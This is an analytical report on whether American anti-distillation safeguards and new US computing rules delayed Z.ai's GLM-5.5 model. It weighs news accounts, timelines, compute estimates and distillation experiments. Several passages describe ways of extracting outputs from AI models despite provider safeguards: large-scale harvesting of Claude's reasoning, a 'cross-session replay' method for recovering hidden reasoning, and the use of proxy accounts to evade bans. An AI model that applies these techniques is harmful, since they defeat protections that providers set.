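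Binding the trace to its conversation causes more ordinary problems. Developers often replace old messages with a summary to shorten a long conversation, trim the output of tools, or change which tools an agent may use. These edits can now cause an error or make the model lose its reasoning. It then has to think again, which takes more time and tokens and can make the answer worse. Most developers need to fix this only once, whereas the loss of the readable trace is permanent. Both companies offer features for shortening conversations safely, and Anthropic also lets developers add or remove an agent's tools midway. Developers who leave earlier messages unchanged also get cheaper, faster processing, because the company can reuse work it has already done on them.

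### What stays exposed

A company cannot hide the output its customers pay for. A finished program has to run on the customer's computer, and a translation has to be readable. Anyone who receives these outputs can train a student model on them, as Alibaba did for its small Qwen models and *AgentConductor* did with GPT-4o's plans.

Xiaomi's alleged campaign shows how much a developer can do with Claude's ordinary output, without access to its hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct software environments from old transcripts, turn long conversations into cleaner examples, write both sides of imagined exchanges between a developer and a model, and judge the quality of answers. Xiaomi wanted the data for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

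Judgements are especially hard to protect. If a developer asks for a score from one to ten, it can use that number for reinforcement learning even if the reasoning behind it is encrypted. It can likewise use a test that checks whether a student model's program works without seeing the reasoning behind the test. OpenAI's revised usage policies, in force since November 20, forbid customers to use its models for grading, ranking, filtering data or creating tasks in order to develop a competing model, even on someone else's behalf. But honest customers also ask for grading, so OpenAI has to work out who is behind an account to enforce this rule.

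## What the November 2026 reports said about GLM-5.5

Within a week after OpenAI's new usage policies took effect, two news organisations reported that anti-distillation measures were hurting Chinese developers. The Information, a technology news site, published its article around November 25, and Reuters followed on November 26. Both relied heavily on unnamed sources. The claim that GLM-5.5 was late comes from Reuters, which said its details had not been reported before.

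### The Information's account

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as "suddenly confronting a dire future" because the US government and American AI companies were both clamping down on methods the developers had long relied on. Parekh (2026), who summarises the article in the newsletter *AI*, writes that the American companies began policing distillation more aggressively in September.

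Chinese researchers told The Information about two safeguards in OpenAI's GPT-6 models and Anthropic's Fable models. The companies supposedly give suspicious accounts weaker answers and put a statistical fingerprint in the text, a slight bias in word choice that readers don't notice but that anyone who knows the pattern can detect. Parekh writes that the researchers say the fingerprint exists, while Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, writes only that they suspect it. "Suspect" is probably the better word, since researchers outside the two companies see only the answers they receive.

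A fingerprint might help OpenAI or Anthropic show later where the text came from, but it would not stop a developer from training on it. Weaker answers would do more damage, especially if the developer trained a student model on them without noticing they were weaker.

The most specific estimate in the article comes from DeepSeek. In internal discussions in October, its researchers estimated that the best Chinese models were about three to six months behind the best American ones. They thought the gap could widen to nine months if distillation became completely impossible, an added delay of three to six months.

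That estimate is a guess by employees of one company about a situation that had not arisen, since customers could still save the models' visible answers. It also concerns Chinese models in general, so readers can't use it to work out how late GLM-5.5 should be.

### What Reuters reported, and on whose word

Reuters based its account of Z.ai on two anonymous people familiar with the matter. The table separates what they said from what people said about Moonshot and from Reuters' own conclusion. It uses the copy of the story in The Business Times and, for some of the claims about Moonshot, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

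| Claim | Kind of claim | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and had not done so | Event | Two people |
| Increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason | Explanation | One of the two |
| Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year | Plan | The same person |
| New US computing rules could push the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later | Forecast | The same person |
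| Safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot's work | Explanation | One person familiar with Moonshot |
| Moonshot's major releases could come a year or more apart, up from six months, if it lost all overseas computing | Conditional forecast | People familiar with the matter |
| Efforts to prevent distillation "have slowed Chinese AI development" | Conclusion | Reuters itself |

The missed date is better supported than the explanation for it, which depends on one person. "Partly" could also mean anything from a few days to most of the delay. It would help to know how that person was connected to Z.ai, because an engineer on the project would know what had held up the training, whereas an investor might only be repeating what managers had said. An employee might also prefer to blame American companies, rather than colleagues, for a late model.

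Reuters' general conclusion about Chinese AI development rests on one person's partial explanation for Z.ai and one person's account of Moonshot. Both could well be right, but they are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Reuters was more careful in its headline, where it wrote that the American measures "threaten" that development.

The person who explained the delay said the safeguards had already contributed to it, while the computing rules, which took effect on November 19, could make it longer. The possible slip into 2027 therefore doesn't show how much delay the safeguards caused.

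### How late is the model?

When Reuters published its story, Z.ai had four days left in November to meet its target. A release in that time was very unlikely, because if Z.ai had hoped to complete training by the end of the year, training was presumably unfinished. Z.ai had apparently not released the model by December 5.

Cornelißen takes the hope of finishing by the end of the year as a newer target than the plan for November, and this is the most natural reading. If so, Z.ai first aimed for November, then for December, and might now miss December as well.

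Chinese coverage supports it. The technology news site 快科技 followed the model through the autumn, and its dates moved before Reuters reported anything:

| Date of report | Expected release | Parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 21 | Late October or early November | 2.5 to 3.5 trillion | Leaked notes from an expert call about Z.ai |
| November 22 | December | Over 3 trillion | 快科技's own account |
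| November 26 | Planned for November, then by the end of the year, possibly 2027 | About 3 trillion | Reuters' anonymous sources |
| November 26 | December | 2 to 3 trillion | Information from an investor roadshow, reported by 快科技 |

The October date comes from 快科技's *国产最大最强大模型GLM-5.5有望月底发布* (2026), which warned that the leaked notes could not be fully confirmed. According to the notes, Z.ai had recently solved a training problem and expected GLM-5.5 to perform as well as Anthropic's Fable. Several cloud providers were already negotiating revenue sharing, and Z.ai wanted to offer the model on a large scale from the first day. These sound like preparations for an imminent launch, though whoever wrote the notes may have been too optimistic.

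Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, had also publicly answered Elon Musk's prediction that Chinese companies would reach Fable's level in 2027, saying it would not take that long. To keep that promise, Z.ai would have to release a model at that level by the end of December 2026.

By November 22, GLM-5.5 was expected in December. 快科技's *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026) said that a smaller model, GLM-5.4, would come out first to fill the gap, and described Chinese developers as short of both funding and computing power. The Chinese technology press had therefore reported the delay four days before Reuters did. Reuters added a second date, in 2027, and an explanation that involved distillation.

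The length of the delay depends on when in November Z.ai meant to release the model. A December release would be between one day and two months late, and a release in the first quarter of 2027 would be between one and five months late. A delay at the lower end would be routine for any software project and would need no special explanation.

### Moonshot and Kimi K4

Moonshot had not missed a release date, although accounts of the delay often mention its next flagship, Kimi K4, alongside GLM-5.5. *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026) reports that Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that pace, its next major model would be due around January 2027.

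Reuters' sources thought that Kimi K4 might not arrive until about the middle of 2027. That is 12 months after K3's release, so it seems to restate the forecast of a longer interval between models and isn't separate evidence of a delay. Both forecasts assume that Moonshot loses all its overseas computing.

There are signs that Moonshot was losing some of its access to computing power. According to Parekh's summary of The Information's article, most of its access to Nvidia chips came through data centres outside China, and it had scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. But Constantin reports that Moonshot was also looking for more capacity in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. If it found enough, the condition behind the forecast would not be met. 陳 adds that computing power inside China could not fill the gap, which makes Europe more important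 than the Chinese chipmakers.

The claim about distillation, by contrast, concerns something that had already happened. A person familiar with Moonshot said that the safeguards had slowed its work and that it had turned to Google's and Meta's models instead. In early December, The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported a similar move towards Google's models by many Chinese developers, citing people with direct knowledge of the matter. This makes it more believable that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had become harder to distil. It doesn't show how much time Moonshot lost, and there is no missed release from which to estimate that.

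### How retellings hardened the claim

Within a day, some outlets were reporting possibilities as facts. The full headline of *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) adds that GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 "Slip Into 2027". In the article, Faisal correctly writes that the computing restrictions "could" push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter. A reader who saw only the headline would think that Z.ai had announced a new date and that Kimi K4 was late too.

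The reported cause also changed. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) states that anti-distillation blocks "have already held up development" of GLM-5.5. It drops the word "partly" and the fact that the claim came from a single anonymous person. Its subheading also names DeepSeek as a company whose flagship models were stalling. The article's only support for this is the DeepSeek researchers' estimate of what might happen if distillation became impossible.

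陳 made a subtler change, combining the two causes. The opening paragraph of 陳's report describes both the computing rules and the safeguards as having already slowed Chinese developers, and gives GLM-5.5's missed date as the first example. Reuters' source had blamed the rules only for a possible further delay.

Other writers kept the qualifications. Constantin attributes the explanation to one person and keeps the word "partly", Cornelißen points out that all the information comes from insiders, and Abdullahi (2026), in *Moonshot AI Reportedly Uses Google and Meta Outputs*, writes that the chip rules "could delay" the next Kimi model. None of these articles independently confirms the delay, because they all rely on the same few people.

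### The denial

Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters. On the evening of November 26, 快科技's *智谱GLM-5.5延期是老外造谣* (2026) said in its headline that the delay was a rumour made up by foreigners. According to a summary on the page, labelled by the site as AI-generated, Z.ai executive Yang Haoyi had called the leaked information false. The summary adds that earlier roadshow information still put GLM-5.5 in December.

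This contradicts Reuters less than the headline suggests. 快科技 accused Reuters of claiming that the model had been delayed to the first quarter of 2027, but Reuters' source had said only that it could be. The same source said that Z.ai had hoped to release it by the end of the year, which fits a plan for December. Both accounts could be true if Yang was denying that Z.ai had moved the model to 2027. They conflict if he was denying that safeguards against distillation affected the timing. In that case, Reuters' account relies on one unnamed person, while Yang, as an executive, has a reason to protect the company's reputation.

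The reports also disagree about the original date. 快科技 described December as the planned month all along, but on October 21 it had expected the model by early November. That earlier date came from unconfirmed notes and may have been wrong. However, Reuters' two sources also remembered a plan for November, so it seems more likely that the date moved than that all of them were mistaken.

快科技 reports, as part of the denial, that training on a cluster of more than 10,000 Huawei Ascend chips was going well, but that Z.ai did not expect the cluster to be fully working until next year. A December release looks doubtful if GLM-5.5 depends on that cluster, and if Z.ai is training the model elsewhere, the cluster's progress is not evidence that the model is on time.

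Z.ai, which is listed in Hong Kong, had not announced a new release date for GLM-5.5 by December 5, and had apparently made no filing there about the date. A release before the end of December would prove the headlines about 2027 wrong, but it would not explain why the model missed November.

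## Whether the measures caused the delay

Reuters' source blamed safeguards against distillation for part of GLM-5.5's delay, but the story doesn't put a size on that part. For the safeguards to have cost Z.ai any time at all, four things have to be true:

- GLM-5.5 missed the date that Z.ai had planned.
- Z.ai intended to train it partly on American models' outputs.
- Those outputs became scarcer or worse early enough to hold up a November release.
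- Other problems would not have delayed the model just as long anyway.

The last condition matters because delays in parallel work do not add up. Suppose that losing access to Claude put Z.ai's fine-tuning data two weeks behind schedule, while pretraining ran four weeks late. The model would come out four weeks late with or without the safeguards, since the data would be ready before the pretrained model was. An engineer on the data team could truthfully say that the safeguards had delayed the team's work, even though they had not changed the release date.

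### What Z.ai planned

The missed date is the best supported of the four. Two people told Reuters about it, and leaked notes had pointed to a release by early November.

The evidence that Z.ai meant to use the outputs of American models is indirect. Anthropic alleges that in June Z.ai was cleaning Claude's reasoning to train "its GLM models", but doesn't specify a version. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, according to Cornelißen, so the material from June and July may have gone into that model first. But if Z.ai had built such a pipeline in June, it probably planned to use it for its next flagship. Reuters' source also implied that Z.ai was relying on American outputs, since safeguards can't delay a developer that doesn't need those outputs.

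The same evidence makes a large effect less likely. In the autumn, Z.ai still had whatever it had collected by July on its servers. Later measures could deprive it only of new material, such as the reasoning of American models released after July, and of a model to act as a judge in reinforcement learning. New material may have mattered a lot, because GLM-5.5 was expected to match Anthropic's Fable, according to the leaked notes, and most of the material that Anthropic says Z.ai took came from the weaker Opus.

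### Which defences came early enough

The table sets the American measures beside what is known of Z.ai's schedule.

| Date in 2026 | American measures | Z.ai's models |
|---|---|---|
| June and July | OpenAI steps up account bans over the summer | Z.ai allegedly collects over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude in 17 days |
| End of August | Anthropic ties reasoning to its conversation for new API accounts | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights |
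| September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra with its original protections; Anthropic starts charging for some blocked requests | |
| October | Anthropic reports that distillers are harvesting 90% to 99% less reasoning | Leaked notes expect GLM-5.5 by early November |
| November 1 to 20 | OpenAI limits accounts per device or card, strengthens its protections with GPT-6.2 and restricts resellers | |
| November 23 | | Z.ai releases GLM-5.4 |
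| November 26 | | Reuters reports that GLM-5.5 is late |

If Z.ai expected to release the model by early November, it was presumably doing post-training by October at the latest. It would have wanted most of its example answers before then.

Anthropic's measures came at a time when they could have caused the delay. They were not complete in early September, when Anthropic wrote that it was still "introducing new methods" against what it calls cross-session replay. In this attack, a collector saves the reference that Claude returns in place of its reasoning, opens a new session, and gets Claude to turn the reference back into text. Anthropic attributes the method to Moonshot and DeepSeek but doesn't link it to Z.ai. The August 31 rule also didn't apply to older accounts at first, so a proxy service with a stock of them could keep using them until Anthropic found and banned them. Even so, the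 fall Anthropic reported in October suggests Claude's reasoning became much harder to get within weeks, just when Z.ai would have been finishing its data.

OpenAI's strongest protection of reasoning came with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In OpenAI's own test, 54.0% of attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded against September's GPT-6 Astra, compared with 0.2% against November's GPT-6.2 Astra. By November, Z.ai should already have had the training examples for a model due out early that month.

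OpenAI's account bans may still have restricted the supply before November, because a collector who keeps losing accounts gains little from a high success rate. But given the 54.0% figure, it seems unlikely that collectors obtained very little in September and October.

Judging is the use that a late measure could interrupt, because it requires access to the judge until reinforcement learning ends. OpenAI's restrictions on accounts in early November could have cut Z.ai off in the middle of a run. However, Anthropic says Z.ai used Claude as a judge, and OpenAI's restrictions would not have affected access to Claude. A developer can also replace a judge more easily than a source of reasoning, and Z.ai's own GLM-5.2 could probably have done some of the scoring.

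The weaker answers that Chinese researchers described to The Information could have caused a delay out of proportion to the number of requests affected. Cornelißen adds that the American companies reportedly redirected some requests to weaker models. A developer that didn't notice might fine-tune its model for weeks, find the result disappointing, search the data for the cause and repeat the training. That would fit a delay that became known late, but nobody has reported that this happened to Z.ai.

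The leaked notes are hard to reconcile with any explanation that relies on Anthropic's measures. On October 21, seven weeks after Anthropic's new rule took effect, the notes still projected GLM-5.5's release within about three weeks. If the notes were right, Z.ai had either allowed for the loss of Claude's reasoning or not yet discovered its effect, and a problem arose or came to light in the following weeks. The notes also mentioned a training problem that Z.ai had recently solved. Models of this size can run into such problems whether or not competitors interfere.

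### The Fable episode

In the one documented case of an American safeguard blocking Z.ai, the company's researchers gave up on using Fable for cybersecurity challenges before the release of GLM-5.3, according to Anthropic.

These safeguards were built to stop Fable from helping anyone break into computer systems, and they would not have stopped Z.ai from asking it about ordinary programming. The case is therefore evidence that a refusal can make Z.ai abandon a teacher model, but it does not test the anti-distillation measures.

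Z.ai also found substitutes in Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's model. It published GLM-5.3 at the end of August, less than three months after Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, and the switch to the substitutes may have taken days. The substitutes may have been worse models to distill from, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they delayed GLM-5.3.

By November, Z.ai may have had fewer models to distil because OpenAI had also tightened its defences. But Moonshot reportedly found Google's and Meta's models good enough to distil. Blocking access to two companies' models should delay a competitor by months only if the remaining models are much worse or take a long time to adapt to, and Z.ai's behaviour in the summer suggests that it adapts quickly.

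### The computing rule

Several reports named the new American computing rule alongside the safeguards, although it had been in force for only a week.

American law already required a licence to send advanced chips to companies based in China, but those companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will give a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies or companies with a Chinese parent. Officials will review applications case by case. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, but it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. A separate provision requires a licence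 for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines how many operations a chip does per second with the precision of the numbers. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, so a developer can't stay under the limit by spreading a training run across linked sites.

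Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. If one of them was training GLM-5.5, the rule did not require it to stop in November. The rule could delay the model further, as Reuters' source predicted, but it can hardly explain why Z.ai had not finished the model before the rule took effect.

Anticipation of the rule might explain a little more of the delay. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule on November 15 in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), but Morrison Foerster notes that the industry had generally expected parts of it. A data centre owner who expected the rule might have refused to renew a Chinese customer's contract in September or October. Such refusals would have hurt Moonshot most, since it trains its models on rented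 computing abroad. Nobody has reported that Z.ai lost such a contract.

It is unclear how the rule would affect Z.ai. According to Constantin, Moonshot depends on foreign data centres, while Z.ai can use its own, which run on Chinese chips. Z.ai may also rent American chips abroad for part of the work, or Reuters' source may have meant an indirect effect, in which developers that lose foreign computing compete with Z.ai for Chinese chips.

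### Chinese chips

In July Z.ai seemed to have solved its computing problem. Chang (2026) reported in *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* that the company had completed a one-gigawatt data centre for training and running GLM models, and that its shares rose 37% in a day. James (2026) reported in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* that Z.ai had switched on part of the site and was running several clusters of 10,000 chips each, none of them from Nvidia.

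However, a gigawatt measures electrical power, and a site can have the power long before it has the chips. 中财网's *Z.AI建成1吉瓦数据中心仅用国产芯片 股价涨37%* (2026) put the number of chips installed there so far at 10,000 or more. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws two kilowatts (an assumed figure), 10,000 chips need 20 megawatts, or 2% of the site's capacity, so the centre may have been nearly empty when the share price jumped.

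Four months later Z.ai was still waiting for its cluster of Huawei chips, which it did not expect to be fully working until 2027. If Z.ai had counted on having the whole cluster in the autumn, the wait alone could explain a delay of weeks or months, though it is unclear whether GLM-5.5 was being trained on that cluster.

Chips from different makers also need different software. In July Z.ai bought XCore Sigma, a company whose compilers and other programs help developers use mixed collections of chips more efficiently. Chang describes the purchase and the data centre as a response to Z.ai's shortage of computing power. Much of XCore Sigma's software is for running finished models cheaply, so the purchase is better evidence of a general shortage of computing power than of problems with training.

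Serving customers also uses chips. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, demand was so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers, 中财网 reports. According to the leaked notes, Z.ai wanted to offer GLM-5.5 on a large scale from the first day, and it might prefer to hold back a finished model until it could. Reuters' account suggests that training was unfinished, so a shortage of chips for serving customers was probably not the main obstacle in November, though it could become one.

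### A model four times as large

GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters. GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on November 23, is built on an existing model with 750 billion, according to The Business Times. A fourfold increase in parameters requires four times as much computing only under certain conditions.

Most recent models of this size use a design called a mixture of experts. The model contains many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The computing needed for pretraining depends on the parameters that are active for each token, and a common approximation is

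$$C \approx 6\,N_{\text{active}}\,D$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $N_{\text{active}}$ the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The total number of parameters does not appear in the formula. A developer could add experts until the model was four times as large and still send each token through the same number of them, in which case $C$ would not change at all.

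Reuters reported only the total number of parameters for GLM-5.5, so the next table uses invented but realistic numbers of active parameters. It assumes 30 trillion training tokens in each case and sustained speeds of 240 trillion operations a second for a Chinese chip and 400 trillion for an H100.

| Total parameters | Active parameters | Operations | Days on 10,000 Chinese chips | Days on 750 H100s |
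|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 billion | 40 billion | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 35 | 278 |
| 3 trillion | 60 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 52 | 417 |
| 3 trillion | 160 billion | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 139 | 1,111 |

Moving to 3 trillion parameters would add between two and a half weeks and three and a half months on the Chinese cluster, depending on a number that outsiders don't know. A developer that stayed just under the American rule's threshold at one foreign data centre could fine-tune models there but, as the last column shows, would need most of a year to pretrain even the smallest model in the table.

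Total size does make training harder in other ways. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 3-trillion-parameter model needs about 48 terabytes before it processes any text, compared with 12 terabytes for a 750-billion-parameter model. The developer has to spread this over more chips, which then spend more time exchanging data and make a failure more likely.

Extra time that Z.ai expected to need would not have made the model late, though, because Z.ai would have allowed for it when choosing the date. Chinese developers were moving to models of this scale well before the autumn, as Chang (2026) reported in June in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*. Training at this scale could explain the delay only if something unexpected happened, such as chips running slower than planned or a run becoming unstable and having to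 restart. Such problems are common when a developer trains its largest model so far on relatively unfamiliar hardware, so they are a strong alternative explanation to the safeguards. However, there is no direct evidence that Z.ai had one after October.

### Releases under the same measures

Safeguards strong enough to delay a flagship by weeks should also have slowed other developers that Anthropic and OpenAI had accused. Cornelißen notes that Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and put Kimi K3.1 Pro on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November. The person who told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot may be right, but the company still released an improved model less than four months after Kimi K3.

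Alibaba and DeepSeek offer a weaker comparison. Anthropic's September report already mentions Qwen 3.7, so Alibaba had developed that model before the strictest measures took effect, and it can't be used to test their impact. In Reuters' account, only Z.ai had missed a date, but companies rarely announce internal deadlines, so Alibaba or DeepSeek could have missed one without outsiders noticing.

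The most telling comparison is between two Z.ai models, GLM-5.4 and GLM-5.5. GLM-5.4 came out just under three months after the weights of GLM-5.3, in the same week that Reuters reported the delay to GLM-5.5. Z.ai built GLM-5.4 on an existing model, so much of the work was presumably in the later stages of training, when a developer uses a teacher model's answers, traces and scores. GLM-5.5 differs mainly in needing a new and much larger base model. If a shortage of outputs from American models had been holding Z.ai back, it should have affected GLM-5.4 at least as much as GLM-5.5. But Z.ai released GLM-5.4 and says that its new design performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

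There are two ways to reconcile this with Reuters' source. Z.ai may have made GLM-5.4 from material it had saved before the autumn. It may also have set a higher standard for GLM-5.5. As a stopgap, GLM-5.4 only had to improve on the previous model, while GLM-5.5 was a flagship supposed to match Fable and could be finished but still not good enough to release. Losing Fable's reasoning could therefore have delayed GLM-5.5 without affecting GLM-5.4. This seems the most plausible way for the safeguards to have contributed to the delay, but it works only if pretraining went well enough that the quality of the post-training data was the remaining problem.

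On the public evidence, trouble with computing or with the larger model is a more likely explanation for most of the delay than the safeguards. The safeguards may well have made extra work for Z.ai and perhaps added some delay. They may also have added none, if the model was going to be late anyway.

### What would settle the matter

Z.ai's training records would be the best evidence. If pretraining finished on schedule and Z.ai then had to wait for data, or if it repeated the fine-tuning after finding bad answers in the data, the safeguards probably caused the delay. If pretraining was still running in November, they probably had little effect on the release date. Z.ai might publish a technical report on GLM-5.5 that gives the number of active parameters and training tokens, the chips used and the length of the run, but it is unlikely to describe unauthorised distillation.

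OpenAI and Anthropic could help show whether the measures caused the delay by publishing weekly counts of the exchanges they attribute to Z.ai from June to November. Anthropic's published figures for Z.ai end in July. A sharp fall in September, without Z.ai switching to another company's model, would support Reuters' source. If Z.ai's traffic had already mostly stopped in August, the autumn measures would have blocked little.

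If Z.ai releases GLM-5.5 in December, with all the safeguards still in place, that would mean they delayed it by weeks at most. If it instead appears soon after Z.ai gets its Huawei cluster fully working, a shortage of computing power will look like the main cause. The model's test results may also help identify the cause. If it knows a great deal but does poorly on long programming and agentic tasks, that would suggest that Z.ai had enough chips but too few good examples, although hurried reinforcement learning could produce the same pattern.

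## How far Chinese models depend on American outputs

People who say that Chinese AI depends on American models may mean that Chinese developers could not have built their current models without American outputs, or only that they would have finished later or spent more. They may also mean that Chinese models will stop improving once developers can no longer get those outputs.

GLM-5.5's delay could at most support the claim about time and cost. If Z.ai releases a better model a few months late, the safeguards will have slowed its progress without stopping it. It would take several models in a row that barely improved on their predecessors to show that a developer's progress had stopped. The events of autumn 2026 can't show whether Z.ai could have built its earlier models unaided, because it still has those models and any answers it saved from American ones.

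### Why a delay does not measure reliance

Suppose that a share $s$ of the work in post-training used American outputs, and that the developer needs $r$ times as long to do that share in another way. If the whole stage used to take one unit of time, it now takes

$$(1-s) + sr = 1 + s(r-1)$$

The stage therefore grows by $s(r-1)$, and very different developers can end up with the same delay. The numbers in this table are invented:

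| Share of work that used American outputs ($s$) | Time to replace it, as a multiple ($r$) | Growth of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 1.05 | 3% |

If post-training normally takes ten weeks, the developers in the first three rows each lose three weeks, even though one used American outputs for six times as much of its work as another. The developer in the last row relied on American outputs as heavily as the one above it but loses only two days, because it has a good substitute.

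Outsiders know neither number for Z.ai. The multiple should also fall over time as a developer finds other teacher models or writes its own examples, so the delay should be longest right after a block. A developer that relies heavily on American outputs can also avoid a delay by releasing a weaker model on schedule.

### The positions in Washington and China

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, according to the investigation in AsiaOne. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, calling distillation one factor among several, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because "data" could include American models' answers.

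US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators at talks in Chengdu in July. The Americans warned that some of the collecting of model outputs could amount to theft of intellectual property, according to three people familiar with the discussions. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official familiar with the talks. Neither the Commerce Department nor China's Cyberspace Administration responded to Reuters. The two sides apparently argued about whether distillation was legitimate, which has little bearing on how much Chinese models gain from it.

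Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It was defending export controls on chips against critics who cite rapid Chinese progress as evidence that the controls have failed. But its disclosure contains only counts of exchanges and the skills they targeted, with no estimate of how much any Chinese model improved. "Significant part" is also vague enough that the US official and the two people who disagreed with the official could all accept it.

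The Center for a New American Security argues that capable Chinese companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if they put so much effort into distillation without benefiting from it. It also points to Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who has urged Chinese AI companies to break free from their "reliance on shortcuts". This is a good argument that distillation helps developers, but it doesn't show that they would be unable to make progress without it, since a company will choose the cheaper option even when the alternative is only slightly worse.

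The think tank concedes that nobody can measure the gain from distillation directly. That would require training a Chinese developer's base model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Test results are ambiguous too. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming tests such as SWE-bench Verified than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, but this may be because programming is easier to distil or because developers are spending their limited chips on skills that customers pay for.

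### When the gap narrowed

The gap the US official referred to has both narrowed and widened. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, another Washington think tank, tracks it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. SCSP estimates from the chart that American models led by about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and about 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158.

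Most of the narrowing therefore happened before anyone had publicly documented large-scale distillation. OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek dates only from late 2024, and Anthropic's largest counts are from the middle of 2026. Distillation could still have been the main reason for the narrowing, since companies published no counts in those years, but most of it would have to be distillation that nobody has described publicly. The gap then widened during 2025, while Chinese companies were distilling on a large scale, if the American security agencies are right. It might have widened further without distillation. SCSP itself warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains.

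Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. A lag of this length would be expected whether Chinese developers were training on each new American model's answers or reading American research and repeating the work with fewer chips.

### What experiments show about the gain

Experiments on openly available models are better evidence than the gap, although their student models are smaller than GLM-5.5. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses several such experiments, including DeepSeek's distillation of its R1 model into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, to estimate how much computing power distillation can save. In the table, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the parameter counts include only the parameters active for each token.

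| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The student models scored lower than their teacher on all three tests, and the smaller ones fell much further behind on the harder tests. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 1.5 points lower than the 32-billion-parameter one on MATH, but 17.1 points lower on the AIME. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of skills. Size should be less of an obstacle for Z.ai, whose models are large.

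The students needed several times less pretraining compute than models that reached similar scores on GPQA Diamond without distillation, and orders of magnitude less on MATH. Epoch AI distrusts the MATH figure because developers can aim distillation at a particular test, so it also considers broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size across several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so it can explain at most part of that saving.

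Epoch AI offers what it calls a weak guess that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs by a factor of several, but probably not ten. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. On these figures, distillation would help Z.ai a lot but would not make up for its shortage of chips.

A saving in computing power can be converted into time. Suppose that a developer's effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows tenfold a year. Losing a threefold saving then costs

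$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 10} \approx 0.48$$

of a year, or nearly six months. This is at the upper end of the three to six months that DeepSeek's researchers expected to lose if distillation became impossible. If a shortage of chips holds the growth to fourfold a year, the same loss costs more than nine months. The growth rates are assumptions, but they illustrate how chip controls make the loss of distillation more expensive. In both cases the developer falls behind once and then goes on improving at its old rate.

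### How many examples a developer needs

Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. By the rough estimate given earlier, Z.ai could have cleaned that much of Claude's reasoning in ten days in June. Anthropic similarly found that fewer exchanges than the campaigns harvested produced significant gains, though it gives no figure.

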